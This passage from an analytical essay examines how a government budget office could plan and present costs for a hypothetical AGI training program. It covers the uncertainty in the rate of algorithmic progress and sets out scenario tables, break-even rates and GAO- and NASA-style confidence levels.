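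METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It claims that AI now sustains the faster pace, but its reasons are redacted. Each account could be true of different months. If nostalgebraist is right about the whole acceleration, a program that already uses reasoning training should not expect a second doubling, and the present pace will last only while developers can keep expanding reinforcement learning. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training computation is already very high and may be impossible to double again.

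*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that scores are inflated because Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. dprkay adds that an index built from benchmarks may tend to produce straight lines, because people write new tests in response to the latest models. If so, a straight line with a kink in it could partly be a product of the index. The one measure on which Epoch AI saw no acceleration was WeirdML V2, a coding test that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

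If AI were speeding up research everywhere, it should also be doing so at Google DeepMind, another leading laboratory. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and investment. The following month, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the October one included supporting figures.

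A fast year raises the five-year total far more if the faster rate continues. Suppose year three runs at 9x because a backlog of research arrives, and the rate then returns to 3x. The total is 729x, three times the total at a constant 3x. If 9x instead continues through year five, the total is 6,561x, although the two cases look the same at the end of year three.

### Why progress could slow down

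Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra expects this to happen faster when AI speeds up research, so that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Under GATE's default equation, if algorithms are improving at 3x a year at the start and research spending stays constant, the yearly gains are about 2.6x, 2.1x, 1.8x, 1.6x and 1.5x. The total after five years is 24x, a tenth of what a constant 3x rate would give. After ten years it is about 110x, compared with 59,000x at the constant rate. These figures illustrate how progress can slow but are not a forecast, because the exponent behind them comes largely from a chess program and real research spending has been growing fast.

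Progress could also slow if developers ran out of ways to improve their training text. In the September 2026 experiment that crossed old and new recipes with old and new text, better data contributed about 1.5x a year and better recipes only 1.24x. If nothing replaced the gains from data, recipes improving at 1.24x a year would give a program less than 3x in five years. Expert-written and model-generated text may keep data improving for longer, but expert-written text costs money for every new subject, and some of its benefit comes only once.

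A slowdown in computing would slow algorithmic progress as well as limit the size of the final run. In the equation that Tadepalli uses, halving research computing slows software progress by 27%. Some methods also help only in large runs, so developers who stop scaling up will find fewer of them. Spending on researchers' use of AI also cannot keep doubling. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that its heaviest users, at the 90th percentile, roughly doubled their usage to $7,500 a day in five weeks. If that figure is based on customer prices, it may overstate OpenAI's cost by a factor of ten, but a few more doublings would still make this usage too expensive.

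Governments or companies may choose to slow AI development. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Kaplan describes how each developer would wait at a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Such a limit would not necessarily slow algorithmic progress as much as it slows pretraining. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better ways to train.

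METR, however, saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Lifland and colleagues now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their simple models, which assumes that the recent pace continues, gives July or September of that year. Their own model failed to predict the current speed-up, so its next forecast may also be wrong, whether too early or too late. The reasons to expect a slowdown are strongest over five to ten years, while the evidence for acceleration covers about one, so a long program could easily go through both.

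### Planning for a change midway

A budget office should enter a separate rate for each year and work out at least the three paths in the opening table. It should then identify which decisions differ between the paths and when it has to make them. In that example, the run would still cost $657 billion at the end of year two, so nobody would buy it then. But a program that plans to train in year five for $11 billion has to order its data center in year two or three, just as the rate changes.

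The office will not know by then that the rate has changed. METR had a year of data, including data on unreleased models, and its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A government watching from outside would probably need longer. The office therefore has to place orders it can enlarge, delay or repurpose. Land, permits and grid connections take a long time to get but cost little compared with chips, so the office can secure enough of them for the slow path and place the last chip orders as late as suppliers allow.

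If the program has ordered $11 billion of computing and the rate then drops to 1.6x, the run will cost $73 billion in year five. The government can find another $62 billion, or it can wait about 2.6 years until $11 billion is enough. Waiting adds about $21 billion, because staff, experiments and other costs come to at least $8 billion a year. That is about $41 billion less than paying for the run in year five, so a fixed-target program should wait unless reaching AGI sooner is worth the difference. The program should also explain this choice to ministers at the start, because a finance ministry that first hears of it in year five will see only a late project that wants more money.

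If the rate rises to 9x instead, $11 billion is enough about 16 months early. The program benefits only if it has chips by then, which is a reason to take delivery in stages rather than all at once in year five. Any chips the final run no longer needs can go to experiments. According to Tadepalli, the program will need them there, because productive researchers lose much of their advantage when they have too few chips.

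The program's own rate matters more than Anthropic's. If AI systems are driving the acceleration, the companies that own the best ones benefit first, and they use unreleased models. A government without access to those models could find its methods becoming 3x more efficient each year while the leaders' methods become 9x more efficient. The efficiency gap would then triple every year, from 3x after one year to 27x after three, and a parity program would need more chips to make up the difference. Access to the leaders' models and methods would help such a program far more than a larger building.

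The program can measure its own rate of algorithmic progress with a yearly training run of fixed size. It should also test the finished models on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed allowance for reasoning, because loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025. If one run shows faster progress than expected, the program can count the gain it has measured, since a method that works will go on working, but it should keep the old rate for future years until a second or third run confirms the new one. It should respond sooner to a run that shows slower progress, because it may need to reserve more power and construction time, and it can cancel a reservation more easily than it can recover a lost year.

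## How to present the error bars

The budget office doesn't have the single cost that ministers will want for the hypothetical program, whose final run would cost $10 trillion today. In year five, that run would cost $27 million if algorithms improve 10x a year and $257 billion if they improve 1.6x a year. The office can report a range, but its width depends on why the office is unsure of the rate of algorithmic progress.

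### Three reasons for doubt

Every study has statistical error, because it works from limited data. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate separately from three families of Meta's models:

| Model family | Annual rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5x | 2x–10x |
| Llama 2 | 4x | 1x–10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 20x | 7x–50x |

Each interval covers only the error in the estimate of how fast algorithms improved. It treats the value of extra computation as exact, although the researchers estimated it from four models per family. So even the statistical error is larger than any one row shows. New data can also widen an interval, as happened with the 2024 baseline.

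Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Recipes and data together improved 1.57x a year in small controlled runs, while the computation needed to catch up with existing models fell 16x a year by MIRI's median estimate. Both figures could be exactly right because they measure different things, so more evidence would not close the gap. The right one for the budget depends on the program's goal.

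Even a well-measured past rate may not continue. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they allowed the trend's slope to change once, capability rose 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Both slopes lie outside the interval, which describes how precisely they knew the average rate and doesn't forecast the rate in a particular year.

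The calculations below use Anson Ho's personal 80% interval of 2x to 50x a year, centred on 10x, from an essay for Epoch AI. The interval covers statistical error and some of the disagreement over measurement, but it describes only current progress. In the same essay, Ho gives roughly a 15% chance that automating AI research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in one year. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted to 2x–50x puts such a gain more than seven standard deviations from the centre, which makes it practically impossible. A planner who applies 2x–50x to the next five years therefore assumes that no such gain will occur.

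### What a pooled average loses

Averaging all the studies may mislead. Four central estimates of the yearly rate are 1.57x from the controlled runs, 3x from the 2024 baseline, 6x from the Rosetta Stone paper and 16x from MIRI. Their geometric mean, the natural average for rates that multiply, is 4.6x a year, or about 2,100x over five years.

An estimate of 4.6x a year suits few programs. Suppose the right rate is 16x for a program that follows the leaders and 3x for one that must reach AGI first. Over five years, the follower's computing requirement would fall about a million-fold, so a budget based on 4.6x would buy about 500 times more computation than the follower needs. The requirement for the program that must be first would fall only 243-fold, and the same budget would pay for about a ninth of the computation it needs.

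Pooling also makes the answer look more certain than it is. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of studies, so four times as many studies with the same spread would halve it. That smaller error would not help determine whether the program needs a catch-up rate or a frontier rate. Every study describes the past, so their average contains no information about whether the rate will last.

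Averaging is reasonable when studies measure the same thing. The office should choose a measure first, average the studies that use it if there are enough of them, and show the result for any rival measure separately. Uncertainty about the future rate should also be handled separately, for example with scenarios in which the rate changes midway through the program.

### Carrying the interval through five years

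On a logarithmic scale 2x and 50x are equally far from 10x, a factor of five either way. Write w for that distance in orders of magnitude, so w = log10(5), or about 0.7. If one unknown rate holds for T years, an error in it recurs every year and the distance grows to T × w. If each year's rate is an independent draw from the same distribution, good years partly cancel bad ones and the distance grows only to √T × w. For correlation ρ between any two years, the general formula is:

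distance after T years = w × √(T + T × (T − 1) × ρ)

| Relation between years | ρ | 80% interval for the five-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown rate throughout | 1 | 32x to 310 million x |
| Partly related | 0.5 | 200x to 51 million x |
| Independent draws | 0 | 2,700x to 3.7 million x |

The median gain is 100,000x in every row. Cost estimators have the same problem when they add up the parts of a large program. An estimator who doesn't specify the correlation between the parts has assumed that it is zero, which makes the range for the total too narrow.

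The first row is the right one for statistical error. If Ho and colleagues have misjudged the value of extra computation, their rate is wrong by the same factor every year. A program that uses a catch-up rate when it needs a frontier rate also repeats its error every year. Independent draws suit only the luck of individual years, such as whether someone makes an advance like the Transformer.

Year-to-year variation in progress adds little to the uncertainty about the long-run rate. If the long-run rate is uncertain by Ho's factor of five either way, the five-year interval is 32x–310 million x. If each year's progress also varies independently by a factor of two, the interval widens to about 28x–360 million x. So if the office can show only one interval, it should use the one for a single unknown rate.

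Neither extreme describes a rate that changes during the program, because the years before the change resemble one another and so do the years after it. The changing-rate paths represent this better than any single correlation. The upper end of the interval also needs a warning. The median gain of 100,000x equals the larger of the two default ceilings on software efficiency in GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, so about half the distribution is above both ceilings.

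### Why the expected cost misleads

The cost factor is the fraction of today's cost that remains after algorithmic progress. If the rate of progress is equally likely to be 2x, 10x or 50x a year, the factors after five years are 1/32, 1/100,000 and about 1/310 million. Their average is 1/96, roughly a thousand times the middle value, and the 2x case accounts for almost all of that average.

With the full lognormal distribution the result is absurd. If s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the cost, the mean is:

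mean = median × e^(s²/2)

Ho's interval gives a standard deviation of 1.256 for one year's rate, so s is 6.28 after five years. The median cost factor is then 1/100,000, but the mean is about 3,600. The run's expected cost in five years is therefore about 3,600 times today's cost, even though the chance of any increase under this distribution is only 3%.

That 3% is itself a mistake. It consists of rates below 1x, at which algorithms get worse, and a program doesn't forget methods it already has. The obvious repair is a lower bound on the rate, with any draw below the bound moved up to it. The mean then falls a long way, but it depends heavily on which bound the planner picks:

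| Lower bound on the annual rate | Mean cost factor | Mean cost of the run in year five | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | $9.8 quadrillion | $27 million |
| 1x | 1/20 | $133 billion | $27 million |
| 1.3x | 1/50 | $54 billion | $27 million |
| 1.6x | 1/105 | $26 billion | $27 million |

The dollar columns assume that hardware improves 1.3x a year. Whether a planner reports $133 billion or $26 billion depends mostly on which bound they choose. The median and the 90th percentile do not change from row to row, which is the main reason to use percentiles.

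Averaging the gain instead of the cost makes the estimate far too low instead of too high. The mean five-year gain under the same distribution is a factor of about 36 trillion, because the cases with fast progress dominate the average. Dividing $10 trillion by that gain gives 27 cents, before any improvement in hardware.

Budgeting to the mean is usually harmless in ordinary government programs. The main American manual on cost estimating, the US Government Accountability Office's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020), calls it a common practice in its section on reserves, *Cost Contingency*, and puts the mean of a typical program between the 55th and 65th percentiles. For the final AGI run, the mean lies above the 99.9th percentile with no lower bound, and is still at about the 91st with a lower bound of 1x.

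A government with many programs should care about its average spending, but nobody would pay quadrillions of dollars for a training run. An expected cost is useful once the office states the most it would pay and what happens above that amount. For example, if the government refuses any run above $100 billion, its expected spending on a run in year five is about $3.3 billion, with a 10% chance that it refuses and has no run that year.

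The presentation should still include the lower bound as a stress test. A bound of 1x a year follows from logic alone. Any higher bound needs evidence, and the MIT ablations make 1.3x defensible. At that rate, the cost of the hypothetical run would take 13 years to fall to $10 billion.

### The rate the program needs

The office can avoid choosing a distribution by working backwards. If the cost has to fall by a factor K in T years, and hardware improves by a factor h a year, the break-even rate of algorithmic progress is:

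g = K^(1/T) / h

The hypothetical program's cost must fall a thousandfold, from $10 trillion to $10 billion. Over five years, that takes a 3.98x reduction each year (the fifth root of 1,000), and dividing by 1.3 gives 3.1x a year. Over ten years, it takes a 2.0x reduction each year, and the same division gives 1.5x.

| Years available | Break-even rate | With hardware at 1.49x | If the run would cost $100 trillion today |
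|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.7x | 6.7x | 17x |
| 5 | 3.1x | 2.7x | 4.9x |
| 7 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 2.9x |
| 10 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.9x |

Ministers can compare these with the published estimates without trusting anyone's probabilities:

| Published estimate | Fast enough for five years (3.1x)? | Fast enough for ten years (1.5x)? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT ablations at small scale, 1.3x | No | No |
| Recipe and data in controlled runs, 1.57x | No | Just |
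| 2024 baseline, 2.8x | Just short | Yes |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 3.5x | Just | Yes |
| Rosetta Stone paper, 6x | Yes | Yes |
| Ho's guess for all training, 10x | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's median, 16x | Only if following others | Only if following others |

The five-year plan depends on which of these estimates the reader believes, but the ten-year plan mostly doesn't. It would be wrong to choose an estimate by counting how many rows agree with it. The first three rows leave out post-training, so a planner who expects recurring gains from it should raise those estimates before comparing them with the others.

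Break-even figures can also show uncertainty about future progress. Over five years, hardware contributes a factor of 3.7, so algorithms must contribute the remaining 269x. If algorithms improve 10x a year, they reach 269x in 2.4 years, and the plan would still work if progress then stopped. At 6x a year, progress has to last 3.1 years. At 3x, it has to last slightly longer than the program does. A budget director might find this the easiest way to discuss a slowdown with people who don't think in logarithms, and it doesn't require a forecast of when the slowdown would come.

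The method's weakness is that it starts from today's cost of an AGI run, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If that cost is actually $100 trillion, the five-year break-even rate rises to 4.9x, which is higher than half of the estimates in the table.

### Tables and charts

A scenario table with rows for, say, 1.6x, 3x and 10x lets readers check the arithmetic with a calculator. But it gives no probabilities, and people tend to take the middle row as the forecast. The office can reduce that risk by labeling each row with the evidence behind it instead of low, medium or high.

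A fan chart plots cost against time, with bands that widen into the future. For the invented run, the 80% band covers $154 billion to $3.8 trillion after one year and $8,600 to $84 billion after five. The vertical axis has to be logarithmic, since on an ordinary scale everything below a few billion dollars would lie flat along the bottom. But a logarithmic axis gives the step from $10 million to $100 million the same height as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. Dollar labels on the bands help show the difference, which matters to a finance ministry. The office should also say whether the bands assume one unknown rate or independent years, because the chart looks much the same either way.

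One-factor-at-a-time charts show which assumption matters most. The analyst changes one input between a low and a high value, holds the others fixed, records the cost and moves on to the next input. The results make a set of horizontal bars, widest at the top, which cost estimators call a tornado chart. Starting from 3x, the run costs $11 billion in year five, and the bars would be:

| Input | Values tried | Cost of the run in year five |
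|---|---|---|
| Annual rate of algorithmic progress | 10x to 1.6x | $27 million to $257 billion |
| Cost of the run today | $1 trillion to $100 trillion | $1.1 billion to $111 billion |
| Hardware improvement | 1.49x to 1.22x a year | $5.6 billion to $15 billion |

Each value tested for an input needs a reason. GAO's *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* rejects changing every input by an arbitrary percentage. Moving the algorithmic rate 10% either side of 3x a year would give a range of $6.9 billion to $19 billion, and a reader would conclude that the rate hardly matters more than hardware. The tornado chart also leaves out the effect of changing several inputs at once, a limitation that GAO's *The Limitations of Sensitivity Analysis* stresses. For example, if the run would cost $100 trillion today and algorithms improve 1.6x a year, it would cost $2.6 trillion in year five,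 ten times the high end of the longest bar.

A cumulative probability curve, or S curve, shows the combined effect of the uncertain inputs on total cost. GAO's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* explains that the analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, and software draws a value from each and calculates the total cost. Repeating this thousands of times produces a curve that shows the chance of staying within any given budget. In GAO's small example, a program has a 50% chance of costing $908,000 or less and a 70% chance of costing $1,096,000 or less.

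A smooth curve can mislead because it looks equally authoritative whatever data went into it. A single S curve made from pooled studies would have all the faults of the pooled average. The office should draw a separate curve for each measure it takes seriously, on the same logarithmic axis, and label each with its source.

| Format | What it is good for | What readers can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario table | Checking the arithmetic | How likely each row is |
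| Logarithmic fan chart | Seeing doubt grow with time | The size of the gaps in dollars |
| One-factor-at-a-time chart | Finding the input that matters most | Several inputs going wrong together |
| Cumulative probability curve | Choosing a budget for a given level of risk | Which measure and distribution produced it |

### Choosing a confidence level

GAO suggests a confidence level of 70% or 80% for high-risk programs but does not prescribe one. NASA has a firmer rule based on a joint confidence level, which NASA (2012) defines as the probability that a project meets both its cost and schedule targets. Under the policy reproduced in NASA (2024), NASA plans and budgets most projects above $250 million at 70% when it approves them for construction, and normally funds them at no less than 50%. Officials who accept a lower level have to justify it in writing.

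That policy, NPR 7120.5F, was still NASA's main project management policy in July 2026, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026). But its end date in NASA's list of directives was August 3, 2026, so an office that borrows the rule should check for a successor. The rule has not stopped cost overruns, which GAO put at nearly $4.7 billion across the 18 major projects in development, with almost three-quarters of that from the Orion crew capsule.

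Applied to the final run alone, a 70% level gives very little protection. The table uses Ho's interval and assumes one unknown rate.

| Confidence | Rate is at least | Run in year five costs at most | $10 billion is enough by year | Total program cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10x | $27 million | 2.7 | $32 billion |
| 70% | 5.2x | $725 million | 3.6 | $39 billion |
| 80% | 3.5x | $5.3 billion | 4.6 | $47 billion |
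| 90% | 2x | $84 billion | 7.2 | $68 billion |
| 95% | 1.3x | $824 billion | 13.8 | $121 billion |

In GAO's example, moving from 50% to 70% confidence adds 21% to the budget. For the run estimated here, the same move multiplies the cost by 27, and moving from 80% to 90% multiplies it by 16. A ministry that set aside $725 million for the run would meet a 70% confidence rule but have only a fifteenth of what it needed if algorithmic progress were 3x a year, the most widely quoted rate.

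The last two columns vary much less. In both, the run waits until $10 billion is enough, and the program's other costs of $8 billion a year are included. Total cost then rises less than fourfold between 50% and 95% confidence. So for a fixed target, the office should fix the budget for the run and show most of the uncertainty in the date.

If the algorithmic rate is the only unknown, the joint confidence level for a $10 billion run within five years is the chance that the rate is at least 3.1x, which is 83%. If today's cost is also uncertain, with an 80% interval of $1 trillion to $100 trillion, the joint confidence level falls only to 82%.

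Changing the measure does far more. The second and third intervals here are illustrative, and the third row suits a planner who expects no further gains from post-training:

| Central rate | 80% interval | $10 billion is enough by year five | By year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2x–50x | 83% | 93% |
| 3x | 1.5x–6x | 48% | 89% |
| 1.6x | 1.1x–2.3x | 1% | 56% |

Reporting only "83% confidence" would hide the most important choice in the budget. GAO's *Chapter 12* has the same fault to a lesser degree.

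GAO's *Chapter 12* describes a cost estimate for three US Coast Guard icebreakers in which the Navy modelled uncertainty only for design and construction, leaving about three-quarters of the lifetime cost without a range. Error bars taken from one study would make an AGI budget similarly incomplete, because they would omit more of the uncertainty than they showed.

Some official rules need changing before an AGI program can use them. GAO warns that funding every program at its 80th percentile can put a whole portfolio above its 95th, because savings in some programs offset overruns in others. That offset largely disappears if a government funds several AI programs that all depend on the same rate of algorithmic progress, because they will mostly go over budget together.

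NASA also sets a new baseline when development costs grow by 30% or more. For a run in year five, lowering the assumed rate from 3x to 2.85x would raise the cost that much, so almost every new study would require a new baseline. NASA's separate trigger, a six-month delay, works better because the hypothetical program would reach it only if the rate fell from 3x to about 2.7x.

Even then, the office should not react to every apparent change in pace. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also indicated an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases where there was none. Reviewing the budget on fixed dates, set before the large chip orders, is safer than revising it after each apparent acceleration.

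### A one-page presentation

GAO's *Survey of Step 11* lists what managers should receive with an estimate, including its purpose, assumptions, sensitivity, confidence level and known problems. GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* adds that assumptions should be specific and measurable, such as "at least 3.1x a year for five years, including post-training" rather than "algorithms will improve rapidly." A page for the invented program that meets both requirements could read as follows.

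| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve up to $50 billion over five years: $8 billion a year for research, staff, data and buildings, and up to $10 billion for the final run. |
| Target | One fixed level of capability, defined by named tests and a limit on computing per task. |
| Assumptions | The run would cost $10 trillion with today's methods. A dollar buys 1.3x as much computation each year. Algorithms, including post-training, improve at one unknown rate. |
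| Rate needed | 3.1x a year to finish in five years, or 1.5x to finish in ten. |
| Chance of finishing by year five | 83% if the rate is around 10x (2x–50x); 48% if around 3x (1.5x–6x); 1% if around 1.6x (1.1x–2.3x). |
| Chance of finishing by year ten | 93%, 89% and 56% on the same three views. |
| Cost of delay | $8 billion a year. At 1.6x the run takes place in year nine, and the program costs about $85 billion in all. |
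| Lower bound | At 1.3x a year the run waits until year 13, and the program costs about $115 billion. |
| If progress stops early | The plan still works after 2.4 years at 10x or 3.1 years at 6x. At 3x it does not. |
| Largest other risk | If the run would cost $100 trillion today, the five-year plan needs 4.9x a year. |
| Outside the estimate | Chip shortages, a change of target, and any need to match other developers. |
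| Independent check | A second team estimates the starting cost and the rate without seeing these figures. |
| Next review | End of year two, before the main chip order, using the program's own yearly test run. |
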